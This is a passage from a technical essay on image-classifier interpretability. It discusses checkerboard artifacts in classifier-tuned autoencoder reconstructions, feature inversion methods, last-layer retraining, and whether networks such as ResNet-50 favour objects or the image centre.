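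The decoder must also be able to distinguish the regions to treat them differently. Its kernels are the same everywhere, so it can only infer whether it is drawing the centre or the border from indirect clues, such as the zeros that pad the edges of the maps. To keep the jay and drop the leaves, it would have to recognise the jay from the features of an encoder trained only to copy images. Thirteen layers may be enough to learn some of this. But even if the classifier relies more on some regions than others, the decoder could still treat the whole frame alike because it can't distinguish them.

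### Where the checkerboards come from

*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) distinguishes checkerboards that arise when a network enlarges its maps from those that arise in the gradients of networks that shrink them. Either could be the cause in Palacio's experiment, where the decoder enlarges the maps and the classifier shrinks them.

Many image-producing networks enlarge their maps with transposed convolutions, in which each value of a small map contributes to a square of pixels in a larger one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* explains that these squares overlap unevenly if the kernel's width is not a multiple of the stride, which is the distance between neighbouring squares. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. Palacio objected in *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacs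 explain this?* that his decoder instead uses unpooling, which puts values back at the positions recorded during pooling. The thesis lists both unpooling and transposed convolutions in the decoder, but if unpooling does all the enlarging, the transposed convolutions have a stride of 1 and their squares overlap evenly except near the edges.

Palacio and colleagues give two more reasons not to blame the decoder's design. The patterns were absent after the first stage of training, and they barely appeared after tuning for VGG16 or Inception v3. The second reason is stronger because the decoder and the starting weights were the same for every classifier. The first shows only that the decoder can avoid a grid while the squared error penalises any regular pattern, and the tuning removes that penalty.

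That leaves the classifier's gradients. A convolution with a stride of 1 applies its kernel at every position, while one with a stride of 2 skips every other position. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image of ones and a two-by-two kernel with three values of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one kernel value, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the other three, which makes a regular grid. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four values, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

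Such a grid can appear in images that another network learns to produce. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* tested this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images from the gradients of a discriminator trained to tell them from real ones. The generated images had strong checkerboards when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but very mild ones when the first layer was ordinary. Palacio's set-up is similar, with the decoder in place of the generator and a frozen classifier in place of the discriminator. In the forum discussion, he agreed that the gradients could indirectly cause the effect.

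One participant in the discussion noticed that classifiers with larger strides had stronger patterns. The table below adds the calculated number of times the first layer's kernel covers each pixel away from the edges.

| Classifier | Width of first kernel | Stride | Times it covers a pixel | Most divided by least | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 | 4 | 4, 6 or 9 | 2.3 | Strong |
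| ResNet-50 | 7 | 2 | 9, 12 or 16 | 1.8 | Strong |
| Inception v3 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2 or 4 | 4.0 | Faint or absent |
| VGG16 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | Faint or absent |

Inception v3 has the most uneven coverage in its first layer but hardly any checkerboard, so uneven coverage can't be the whole explanation. Palacio raised the same counterexample. The participant guessed that Inception v3 avoids the checkerboard because its later layers with a stride of 2 run in parallel with layers that have a stride of 1, so the gradient can reach each pixel by several paths.

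Later layers in ResNet-50 could also add to its grid. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that some of ResNet-50's convolutions have a one-by-one kernel and a stride of 2. Such a layer reads a fixed quarter of the positions in its input map and sends gradients back only to that quarter. The same study reconstructed images from one network's features and compared them with the originals using a second network. The reconstructions scored relatively better if both networks shrank their maps with strided convolutions.

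This may help explain why VGG16, which has no strided convolutions, did much worse on ResNet-50's images than AlexNet and Inception v3 did. But it doesn't explain why ResNet-50 did badly on AlexNet's images, since both networks use strides.

Max-pooling is another source of fine patterns in gradients. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found checkerboards in ResNet-50's gradients after max-pooling and much weaker ones after average pooling. It reported similar results for VGG16, so it is surprising that VGG16's reconstructions have almost no grid. One possible reason is that max-pooling sends the gradient to whichever value was largest, and the position of that value changes from photograph to photograph, whereas a stride favours the same positions every time. Over 1.2 million training photographs, the decoder might average out the effects of max-pooling but accumulate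 those of the stride.

Muzellec and colleagues also found a similar build-up of fine detail in the gradients of an untrained ResNet-50. Much of this pattern therefore comes from the network's architecture rather than from training. The finest detail also adds little information about how the classifier behaves. After filtering it out, they could still predict the classifier's response to changes in the image almost as well as with the full gradient.

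Palacio replies that the origin and shape of the pattern don't matter, only that it is constant. This is a good defence of his first answer, that not all the information is equally useful.

The origin of the grid matters a lot, however, for his answers about regions. The stride is the same across the whole image, so a grid that comes from it will have the same spacing on the bird as on the leaves, and in the middle as at the edges, even if the classifier hardly uses the edges. A preference could appear only in the strength of the pattern, for instance as a fainter grid on the bird, and neither the paper nor the thesis measured that strength by region.

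### How much the patterns rule out

The argument from constant patterns also requires a network to have such patterns, and VGG16 and Inception v3 have hardly any. Inception v3's yellow-brown tint covers the whole frame, but a uniform tint removes little information from any region, so it doesn't show which regions the classifier could do without. The answers on objects and centres therefore rest mainly on two other networks, both of which begin with a wide kernel and a stride of more than 1.

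For these two networks, the reconstructions count against a simple kind of selection, in which the classifier keeps some regions whole and discards the others. If ResNet-50 needed every pixel of the jay and none of the leaves, damage to the bird would have raised the classification error, and the tuning would have pushed the decoder to keep the bird clean. Instead, the grid runs across both object and background, and ResNet-50 classifies the reconstructed images slightly better than the originals. So it doesn't need every detail of the object or, by the same reasoning, every pixel in the centre.

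But few people who think classifiers favour the object have such a switch in mind. The preferences that Ma and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues measured are matters of degree. ResNet-50 could sample the bird and the leaves at the same even spacing but give the samples from the bird four times the weight, and the grid would look the same as it would with equal weights.

### A test by region

A better test could start from Palacio's existing reconstructions. The simplest measurement is the squared error inside and outside an object mask, compared with the error of the untuned autoencoder in the same place. For a region R with |R| pixels, the increase due to tuning is

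$$\Delta_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\Big[(x_i-\hat{x}_i^{\text{tuned}})^2-(x_i-\hat{x}_i^{\text{untuned}})^2\Big]$$

The difference between the background's increase and the object's would then be positive if tuning had damaged the background more.

The untuned baseline is necessary because some things are harder to reconstruct than others. Suppose the untuned error is 0.0016 on a finely feathered bird that fills 20% of the frame, and 0.0006 on the smooth background. These invented figures average 0.0008 over the frame, close to the error that Palacio and colleagues measured on ImageNet. If tuning raises the errors to 0.0056 and 0.0046, both have risen by 0.0040, so the bird's higher final error does not show that tuning preserved it less well than the background.

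To compare the centre with the borders, the frame can be divided into four concentric regions of equal area. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, centred squares with sides of 112, 158 and 194 pixels would separate the regions, each containing about 12,500 pixels. The masks and rings should be used together, so that birds near the edge can be compared with leaves in the middle.

Squared error would also count the exaggerated wing bars as damage, so the test should include nMI for each region. But nMI comes out too high when a region supplies too few values, because chance pairings look like predictability. A joint histogram of 256 by 256 brightness levels has 65,536 cells, and an object that fills 20% of the frame supplies only about 30,000 colour values. A small object would therefore seem better preserved than a large background even if tuning had affected both equally. Drawing equal numbers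 of pixels from both regions and using fewer brightness levels would reduce this bias.

These measurements would show where the existing decoders changed the image, but not which pixels they kept unnecessarily. Identifying those pixels would require new tuning, with a penalty on information added to the classification error. Raising the penalty in steps would show whether the leaves disappear before the bird does. The penalty would have to cover the pooling positions as well as the code, or the decoder could still use those positions to reconstruct the background without penalty. Alternatively, the decoder could enlarge its maps without the recorded positions, although its untuned reconstructions would probably be less exact.

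The last requirement is a control with a randomly initialised classifier of the same design. The results of Muzellec and colleagues for an untrained ResNet-50 suggest that such a classifier could produce much of the grid. The random classifier's labels would be meaningless, so the decoder would have to learn to preserve the classifier's own output on the original photograph instead of the correct label. For a fair comparison, the decoder for the trained classifier would need the same objective. Even without training, the random classifier may respond more to a jay's high-contrast feathers than to plain sky, and less to the corners, where its kernels overlap less often. A preference could be attributed to training only if it were stronger in the trained classifier than in the random one.

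## Whether information that can be recovered is information the classifier uses

A decoder that reconstructs an image from one of a classifier's internal features can use only the information that remains at that layer. This removes one weakness of Palacio's experiment, in which the decoder received details of the whole photograph whether or not the classifier needed them. But the reconstructions show only what a decoder can recover from the feature, and the prediction may depend on more or less information than that.

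The sum of all the pixel values, the toy feature that Ma and colleagues describe, depends equally on every pixel but reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If n pixels vary independently, each with variance v, the best linear estimate of one pixel from the sum leaves a variance of

$$v\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Knowing the sum removes 1% of the variance of each pixel when there are 100 pixels, and less than 0.001% of the variance of each colour value in a typical input, which has 150,528 of them.

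A decoder can also recover information about a pixel that has no effect on the feature, if the network uses a correlated neighbour. If the pixel has variance v and its correlation with the neighbour is ρ, predicting it from the neighbour leaves a variance of v(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.95, the decoder can recover about 90% of the pixel's variance.

The smooth sky behind a jay is easy to fill in from a few samples, but the fine bars on its wing are not. A reconstruction could therefore be more accurate in the background even if the classifier is more sensitive to the bird.

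### Two ways to invert a feature

Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced one of the two classic methods in 2015. It starts from an arbitrary image z and adjusts the pixels until the network's feature for z matches the feature h(x) of the original photograph x:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \;\lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert^2 + R(z)$$

Many images can have nearly the same feature, so *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the solution as a set of images. The starting image and R, a penalty on images that look unnatural, determine which of these images the search finds. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran the search from three random starting images. The three resulting images matched the feature about equally well, but none closely resembled the original photograph.

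Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) instead trained a decoder to turn features into images in a single pass. This is much faster, but a decoder trained on squared error learns to average the possible images. If a feature fits bright leaves and dark leaves equally well, the output with the lowest expected error is leaves of medium brightness. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, explain that such decoders are blurry wherever the images that share a feature differ.

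The choice of reconstruction method has a large effect on the result. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, applied both optimisation and a trained decoder to the deepest features of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Optimisation scored 0.075 on structural similarity, where an exact copy scores 1, and the decoder scored 0.159. Both methods used the same features, so at least the lower score understates what those features retain.

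Shu's own method scored 0.417, but it uses more information than the feature contains. It sends the feature backwards through the network using derivatives calculated at the original photograph. Those derivatives depend on which units were active and which value was the largest in each pooling window, so they can restore details that the deepest feature has lost. The comparison also depends on the size of the images. For a ResNet-18 on enlarged CIFAR-100 images, the trained decoder scored higher than Shu's method, 0.603 to 0.329, but it scored lower, 0.275 to 0.444, when Shu compared the same pictures at their original 32 by 32 pixels.

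### Layout and background in the last feature map

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, decoded with a diffusion model that had already learned to produce natural pictures. They trained an additional network to steer this model with a classifier's last feature map, which for ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 values each. They also tried steering it with only the average of the cells. As a baseline, they gave it only the names of a class and a broader category. They made 10,000 pictures each way and had the classifier label them.

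| Classifier | Same label as the original photograph, from the full map | Same label as the original photograph, from the average | Correct label, from the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

Pictures reconstructed from the full map kept the layout of the photograph. Those from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and SwinV2, a transformer, also closely matched its colour and fine detail. ResNet-50's often changed the colours and textures. Pictures reconstructed from only the average sometimes kept the subject but did not keep the arrangement.

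All three classifiers average the cells before they calculate class scores, so rearranging ResNet-50's 49 cells would not change its label. The jay's position in the frame can therefore be recovered from the map but has no effect on the rest of the calculation, although earlier layers may have used it.

A decoder can also fail to recover information that the classifier uses, as happened with the averaged features. The classifier calculates its label from these features alone, so a perfect decoder would produce pictures with the original label every time. Only about a fifth of this decoder's pictures had it.

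Neukirch and colleagues also examined how ConvNeXt represents photographs of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds. They split its features into three components and reduced one at a time to a quarter of its strength. They then generated pictures from the same random noise with and without the change to see which pixels differed. One component corresponded to the sky or other background, another to the bird's head and breast, and the third to branches and leaves. The features just before the final layer therefore still contain information about the surroundings, at least partly separate from information about the bird. Testing whether ConvNeXt uses the branches would also require passing the altered features through the final layer to see whether the score for "indigo bunting" drops.

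How much of an image can be recovered also depends on the training task. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images, among other tasks. Decoders trained on their features reconstructed photographs better from SigLIP2 at all four resolutions. At the lowest resolution, both encoders output exactly as many numbers as the photograph contains, so the difference doesn't come from the size of the features. The scores cover whole images and don't show whether the extra detail lies on objects or backgrounds.

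Shu compared the object and the background in a study of convolutional classifiers, using photographs of birds and pets. Shu inverted each channel (one of the maps in the last layer) separately, and single channels showed the whole scene. Shu then added up the pictures, weighting each by the classifier's weight for the predicted class. The sum of the positively weighted channels and the sum of the negatively weighted ones had similar shares of their energy on the object. Combining the two sums cancelled much of the background, so the object's share was much higher.

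For example, suppose the bird and the leaves each cover two pixels. A channel with weight 1 has values (2, 1) on the bird and (2, 1) on the leaves, and a channel with weight −1 has (1, 2) on the bird and (2, 1) on the leaves. Each channel has half its energy on the leaves, but the weighted sum is (1, −1) on the bird and (0, 0) on the leaves. A decoder could recover the leaves from either channel, although the leaves add nothing to the sum.

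This could explain how a network can retain the background and still favour the object. The evidence is weaker than the example suggests, because every channel's picture passes back through the same early layers, which may add some of the scene that the pictures share. Shu also found no such concentration on the object in a vision transformer tested on pets.

### Backgrounds supplied by the decoder

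A generator can produce a convincing background without any information from the photograph. Given only a class name, Neukirch and colleagues' generator made pictures that ResNet-50 labelled correctly 68% of the time. Their backgrounds came entirely from what the generator had learned about such scenes. A convincing picture that gets the right label is therefore weak evidence that a feature retained the background.

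Perera and colleagues trained a generator to recover images from the features of several current networks, and their results show how realism and accuracy can differ. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt. PSNR measures agreement with the original pixels, and higher is better. FID compares the statistics of the reconstructions with those of real photographs, and a lower value means that they look more natural.

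| ConvNeXt's features | Output | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Approximate average of the images that fit | 21.87 | 50.75 |
| Intact | One generated image | 20.78 | 4.19 |
| Heavily compressed | One generated image | 16.78 | 10.28 |

The averaged image is closest to the original pixels but looks the least natural. After compression, the squared error of the generated image is about two and a half times as large, but it still looks far more natural than the average from intact features because the generator fills in what compression has removed.

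That compression lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point, so the classifier could do without a great deal of recoverable detail. It may still have used that detail when it was available.

Generating several images from one feature helps to identify invented details, because details that vary between the images do not come from the feature. Details that stay the same are harder to interpret. A decoder trained on jays in trees may draw leaves every time only because the feature indicates a jay. Testing the decoder on images of jays pasted onto beach scenes would help to show where the background comes from. If the decoder drew sand, the feature must have retained something of the beach, and if it drew leaves, they must have come from the decoder's training.

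### A reference autoencoder

Decoders also blur and distort images for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) controls for this with a method called ClaDec. It trains a decoder to rebuild images from one layer of a frozen classifier. It also trains a reference autoencoder of the same design, whose encoder and decoder both learn only to reproduce the image. If both reconstructions lose the texture of a handbag, the decoder may be the cause. A lost detail is evidence about the classifier only if the reference autoencoder preserves it.

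The main tests used Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Handbags decoded from the classifier's last layer, which has just ten values, came out uniformly grey with typical shapes, while the reference better preserved their individual grey tones and outlines. The reconstruction error was 28.1 for the classifier and 7.3 for the reference. Yet a new classifier reached 90.4% accuracy when trained on the classifier's reconstructions, against 84.5% when trained on the reference's. The classifier's last layer therefore retained less of the picture overall, but more of the information that helps to identify it.

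Schneider and Vlachos also varied how long the classifier had trained before they decoded its last convolutional layer.

| Passes through the training images | Classifier's accuracy | Error from classifier's features | Error from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.45 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 51% | 6.42 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 89% | 6.61 | 3.30 |
| 64 | 90% | 6.08 | 3.34 |

The untrained classifier performs at chance level, but its features allow better reconstructions than the trained one's. Information can therefore be recovered well from a network that hasn't learned to use it. In the table, the fully trained classifier's error exceeds the reference's by 2.74, and the untrained classifier's exceeds it by 2.11. Most of the gap could thus arise because neither classifier learned to copy images. This limits the reference as a control and makes an untrained classifier a useful second one.

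In another test, Schneider and Vlachos trained the decoder only to lower the classification error, with no reward for resembling the original. It produced black and white patterns that people could not recognise, though a new classifier trained on them still reached 91% accuracy. Palacio's second stage used the same kind of error, so the jay and leaves in his reconstructions are probably recognisable largely because his decoder started from nearly perfect copies.

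Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, tested whether reconstructions help people predict a classifier's output. They reconstructed images from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 and faded everything to white except the parts that a Grad-CAM importance map highlighted. In one case, a neon sign that the network had misclassified as a television looked like a screen in the reconstruction. They then asked 98 people to guess the network's top label for 30 photographs, choosing from four labels or "can't tell". Forty people saw the reconstructions and 58 saw only Grad-CAM maps, along with the photographs.

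| Network's prediction | Correct guesses with reconstructions | Correct guesses with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (14 photographs) | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Right (16 photographs) | 75.5% | 95.9% |

Over all 30 photographs, the two groups did about equally well, at 57% and 55%. The reconstructions helped only when the network was wrong, and even then accuracy was 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four labels. Still, the reconstructions contained traces of the mistaken label that the photograph and the Grad-CAM map didn't reveal. A second decoder, trained on ImageNet photographs instead of the original collection, produced similar features in the examples shown, which makes it less likely that they were artefacts of the first. But because Grad-CAM determines which parts are visible, the method can't show how much of the remaining background the network retains.

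### The same features with different predictions

Last-layer retraining gives the clearest evidence that the information recoverable from a classifier's features can differ from the information the classifier uses. A researcher freezes every layer except the last and trains a new last layer on a small set of photographs in which the background doesn't predict the label. Suppose the frozen features include an object value o, which is 1 for a jay and −1 for a gull, and a background value b, which is 1 for leaves and −1 for a beach. The classifier returns "jay" if a weighted sum of o and b is positive.

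| Photograph | o | b | Score with weights 1 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay in leaves | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gull on a beach | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Jay on a beach | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gull in leaves | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With the original weights of 1 and 2, the classifier always follows the background. If 95% of photographs show the bird in its usual surroundings, it gets those right and the rest wrong. After retraining changes the weights to 1 and 0, it gets them all right. The features contain both the object value and the background value before and after retraining, so any decoder attached to them would return exactly the same picture for both classifiers.

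Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks behave similarly. Networks trained on data with misleading cues still learned the features of the object, even when the misleading features were much simpler. In some cases they did so without any training examples that broke the usual pairing of cue and object. Retraining the last layer matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of such cues. A few minutes of this retraining on one graphics processor also significantly reduced the reliance of large ImageNet networks on backgrounds and textures.

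Retraining fails if the frozen layers never learned a good object feature. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that, in a simplified model, the layers learn object features well only if the noise that keeps those features from predicting the label perfectly is much smaller than the corresponding noise in the misleading features. Accuracy also suffers if the object feature makes up only a small part of the representation, because the new layer then has to amplify it. So when retraining fails, the object information may be missing or merely too weak for a new last layer to use.

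Where a label can be read inside a classifier is an equally poor guide to what the classifier uses. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, calculated a class score for every patch in the late layers of vision transformers. The object's patches scored higher on average than the background's in 98.4% of photographs for a standard ViT-B/16, but in 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimiser, although both models classify accurately. The figure was 2.0% for CLIP-B/16, which matches images with text.

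Unlike Karjauv's cell scores, these scores do not average to the actual prediction, because most transformer classifiers apply their final layer only to a separate class token, which gathers information from the patches. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a small transformer can carry out the same optimal classification rule with many different sets of weights. Some of these sets give higher scores to the object's patches and others give higher scores to the background's, so two networks can assign the same label to every image but produce opposite score maps.

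### Interventions that a reconstruction needs

A feature can retain more information than a decoder recovers from it, so a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is gone. The table relates the main methods to the five meanings of reliance.

| Method | What it can establish | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising an image | Recoverable, hence retained | The detail appears from many starting images and doesn't come from the penalty |
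| Trained decoder or generator | Recoverable, hence retained | The detail follows the photograph even when the background is unusual |
| Classifier-tuned autoencoder | The whole reconstruction is sufficient | The classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions doesn't fall |

Reconstructing the input doesn't show that the classifier uses a particular region, or that the region is sufficient or necessary for the classification. For a photograph of a bird among leaves, a researcher can test whether the classifier uses the leaves by replacing the part of a feature map that covers them with the same part from another photograph, running the remaining layers and comparing the scores. Keeping only the part that covers the bird tests whether it is sufficient, and removing only that part tests whether it is necessary, with random regions of equal area as controls. Because deep features mix neighbouring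 pixels, a cell on the bird may also contain information about the leaves, so the researcher should make the same changes in the photograph itself.

Two of the studies above include interventions of this kind. In the work on inversion from the original photograph, Shu disabled the groups of internal features that most favoured the current prediction. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, this reduced the prediction's margin more than disabling random groups of the same size did. In the study of channels, Shu ranked a classifier's channels by how much of their inverted picture lay on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of them and tested the classifier on other photographs of the breed. The average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels most concentrated on the tail were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when those channels were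 removed last. The tail is part of the cat, so this test doesn't compare the object with the background. Repeating it with the channels ranked by their share of the background would make that comparison.

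## Whether a preference for the centre belongs to the classifier or to the photographs

Most tests that compare the object with the background leave the object where the photographer put it, usually near the middle, so they can't separate a preference for objects from a preference for the centre. Separating the two requires moving the object. It also requires knowing how strongly the training photographs are centred, because a network could have learned its preference for the centre from them.

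### Where ImageNet's objects are

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used ImageNet's bounding boxes to give each class a centre score. If (Iₓ, I_y) is the middle of the image and (Oₓ, O_y) the middle of a box, the box scores

$$1-\max\big(|I_x-O_x|,\;|I_y-O_y|\big)$$

and the class gets the average over its boxes. With positions as fractions of the frame, a box in the exact middle scores 1, and one that is off by 30% of the width and 10% of the height scores 0.7. A separate size score averages the share of the frame that the boxes cover. Most classes are highly centred, and the object takes up about half of the frame on average. Toy shops have the highest score on both measures, volleyballs are the least centred and balance beams the smallest. Objects rarely appear in the corners.

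A large object will almost inevitably have a high centre score. A box that covers half of the frame must span at least half the frame's width and height, so it contains the midpoint wherever it lies. If it also has the frame's proportions, its centre score is at least 0.85, and even in a corner it covers 84% of the central quarter of the image. So in a typical ImageNet photograph, the object and the centre largely overlap.

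*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) also found that the sizes and locations of objects in ImageNet are extremely biased. Small shifts had little effect on the networks' output when an image followed photographers' usual framing, and more effect when it didn't. This suggests that the networks learned to tolerate shifts mainly around the usual placements.

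Some of the border never reaches the classifier. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to prepare a photograph for testing, which is to shrink it until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. This removes 49% of the area of a 3:2 photograph, whatever the network's weights are.

### Moving the object to a corner

To separate position from size and background, Fatima and colleagues built a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. They cut out the contents of each bounding box and filled the hole with an image generator. They then pasted the cut-out into the middle or the top right corner of either the photograph's own background or a random one. The cut-outs had sides of 56, 84 or 112 pixels, which cover 6%, 14% and 25% of a 224 by 224 pixel frame.

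The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one with plain training and one with heavier augmentation. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by erasing patches or blending two photographs.

| Training | Side of object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
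| Plain | 84 | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| Plain | 112 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Augmented | 56 | 49.1% | 38.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Augmented | 84 | 65.7% | 58.5% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Augmented | 112 | 72.9% | 68.2% | 45.1% | 36.4% |

For the plainly trained network, moving the smallest object to the corner on its original background lowers accuracy by 6 points. Giving it a random background instead lowers accuracy by 30 points, and halving its side from 112 to 56 pixels lowers it by 27. Position therefore matters much less than background or size, and for the largest object it hardly matters at all. On random backgrounds, moving the smallest object to the corner lowers accuracy by only 1.7 points, but accuracy there is already so low that this is a fifth of the remaining correct answers, about the same proportion as on the original background.

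The augmented network is more accurate than the plain one on ordinary photographs (80.3% against 76.1%), but it loses more accuracy in every row when the object is moved to the corner. With an 84-pixel object on a random background, it loses 13 points. When the object is in the corner of a random background, it does worse than the plain network at all three object sizes. Fatima and colleagues suggest that standard augmentation may emphasise misleading background features. The two networks have the same design but favour the centre to different degrees, so the preference can't come from the design alone.

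The pasting also affects the comparison. Most objects were originally near the middle, so most of the filled-in holes are there too. An object pasted in the middle tends to cover the hole, while one pasted in the corner covers intact background and leaves the hole visible. Part of the corner's disadvantage on the original background may therefore come from lost context. The cut-outs are also rectangles that still contain some of their old surroundings, and Fatima and colleagues tested only one corner.

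They found a similar pattern in five other pre-trained networks, including another ResNet-50. With objects on their own backgrounds, accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower in the corner than in the middle for 56-pixel objects, and less than 6 points lower for 112-pixel objects. Misleading backgrounds can make position matter more. When Fatima and colleagues put dogs and box turtles on backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as volleyball courts, a ConvNeXt's accuracy on 112-pixel objects fell from 45.4% in the middle to 17.0% in the corner. On the original backgrounds, it fell only from 83.2% to 79.8%. But CoAtNet, which combines convolutions with attention, was 5 points more accurate in the corner than in the middle on the misleading backgrounds.

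Retraining almost removed the difference. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from every combination of size, position and background. It then classified 56-pixel objects on their own backgrounds correctly 62.3% of the time in the middle and 60.8% in the corner. On random backgrounds the figures were 54.6% and 54.5%. The test used the same corner as the training, so the network may not do as well in other places. Still, a convolutional network can learn to recognise objects about equally well in both positions.

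### Other positions and larger training sets

In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted objects that filled 20% of the image onto uncluttered backgrounds, at 441 positions across the whole frame. They expressed each network's accuracy at each position as a percentage of its accuracy at its best position. Vision transformers did much better near the edges than ResNets with similar ImageNet accuracy. One explanation they suggest is that the ResNets pad their feature maps with zeros and the transformers don't.

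Each position marks the middle of the object, so an object at the edge is partly outside the frame, and in a corner only a quarter of it may be visible. Some loss near the edge is therefore unavoidable. Comparing the networks is more informative, because the same parts of the objects are missing for both.

In an earlier experiment with the same images, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks became less sensitive to an object's location as their initial training set grew. Relative accuracy rose more in the outer regions than in the inner ones. A larger training set probably contains more photographs with objects in unusual places, though it also improves a network in other ways.

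### Zooming in on different parts of a photograph

Taesiri and colleagues measured how accurate a classifier could be with the best framing of each photograph. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid. They counted a photograph as correct if the classifier got at least one of the 324 versions right. ResNet-50 rose from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet, and AlexNet from 56.2% to 90.0%. With a combined set of original and corrected labels, a vision transformer reached 98.9%. These figures are upper limits, because choosing the right version requires knowing the answer. Random guesses would score 32.4% with as many attempts.

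When Taesiri and colleagues scored the nine positions separately, the central one was always best. On ImageNet, it led the others by only about 1 to 5 points. The lead reached about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, and 23 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in controlled viewpoints and settings.

This test mostly measures where the useful evidence lies in the photographs, not which part of its input the classifier favours, because at all but the smallest scales each crop fills the input with a different part of the picture. The objects in ImageNet could still be strongly centred despite the centre's small lead there. An object that fills half of the frame extends into most of the crops, and at the smallest scales every crop can contain the whole photograph.

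One result counts against a strong preference for the centre. Enlarging ImageNet-A photographs and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. If the network already ignored everything outside the middle, removing the surroundings would have helped little. But enlarging also makes the object bigger, and the results for different object sizes suggest this could account for much of the gain.

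### How position enters a convolutional network

The edges of an image make a convolution's response to a jay depend on where the bird is, even though the convolution applies the same kernel everywhere. Most networks surround each map with a border of zeros, known as zero padding, to keep it the same size from layer to layer.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show how even one layer can use the edge to tell positions apart. In a row of five pixels, a kernel that copies every value one place to the left moves a bright pixel from position 5 to position 4. A bright pixel at position 1 would move to position 0, which is outside the map, so it disappears. Taking the largest value in the map then gives 1 for the pixel that started at position 5 and 0 for the one that started at position 1. In their experiment, a network with a single five-by-five kernel learned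 to tell perfectly whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right.

Deeper networks can tell the two locations apart far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded the images with black borders of increasing width, and a ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels, whereas no pixel in a standard ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Networks with kernels trained on ImageNet succeeded from further away than networks with random kernels, so ordinary training strengthens the location signal.

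The padding also stands out from plain areas of the image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed a traffic-light detector an image made entirely of zeros. The first layer's output was constant, because each kernel adds the same offset everywhere. The second layer padded this constant with zeros, which created a step at the border and a one-pixel frame of different values in its output. The frame thickened with each layer and eventually spread inwards. In the finished detector, it produced a band where the score for a clearly visible traffic light fell to 7%. Moving the scene up or down made the same light detectable again.

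Border pixels are also used in fewer calculations than interior ones, and Alsallakh and colleagues point out that this difference grows exponentially over the layers. The table shows the number of paths from one pixel to the output for a stack of three-by-three convolutions with the usual padding and no pooling.

| Layers | Paths from an interior pixel | Paths from a corner pixel | Corner relative to interior |
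|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 31% |
| 3 | 729 | 169 | 23% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1,225 | 19% |

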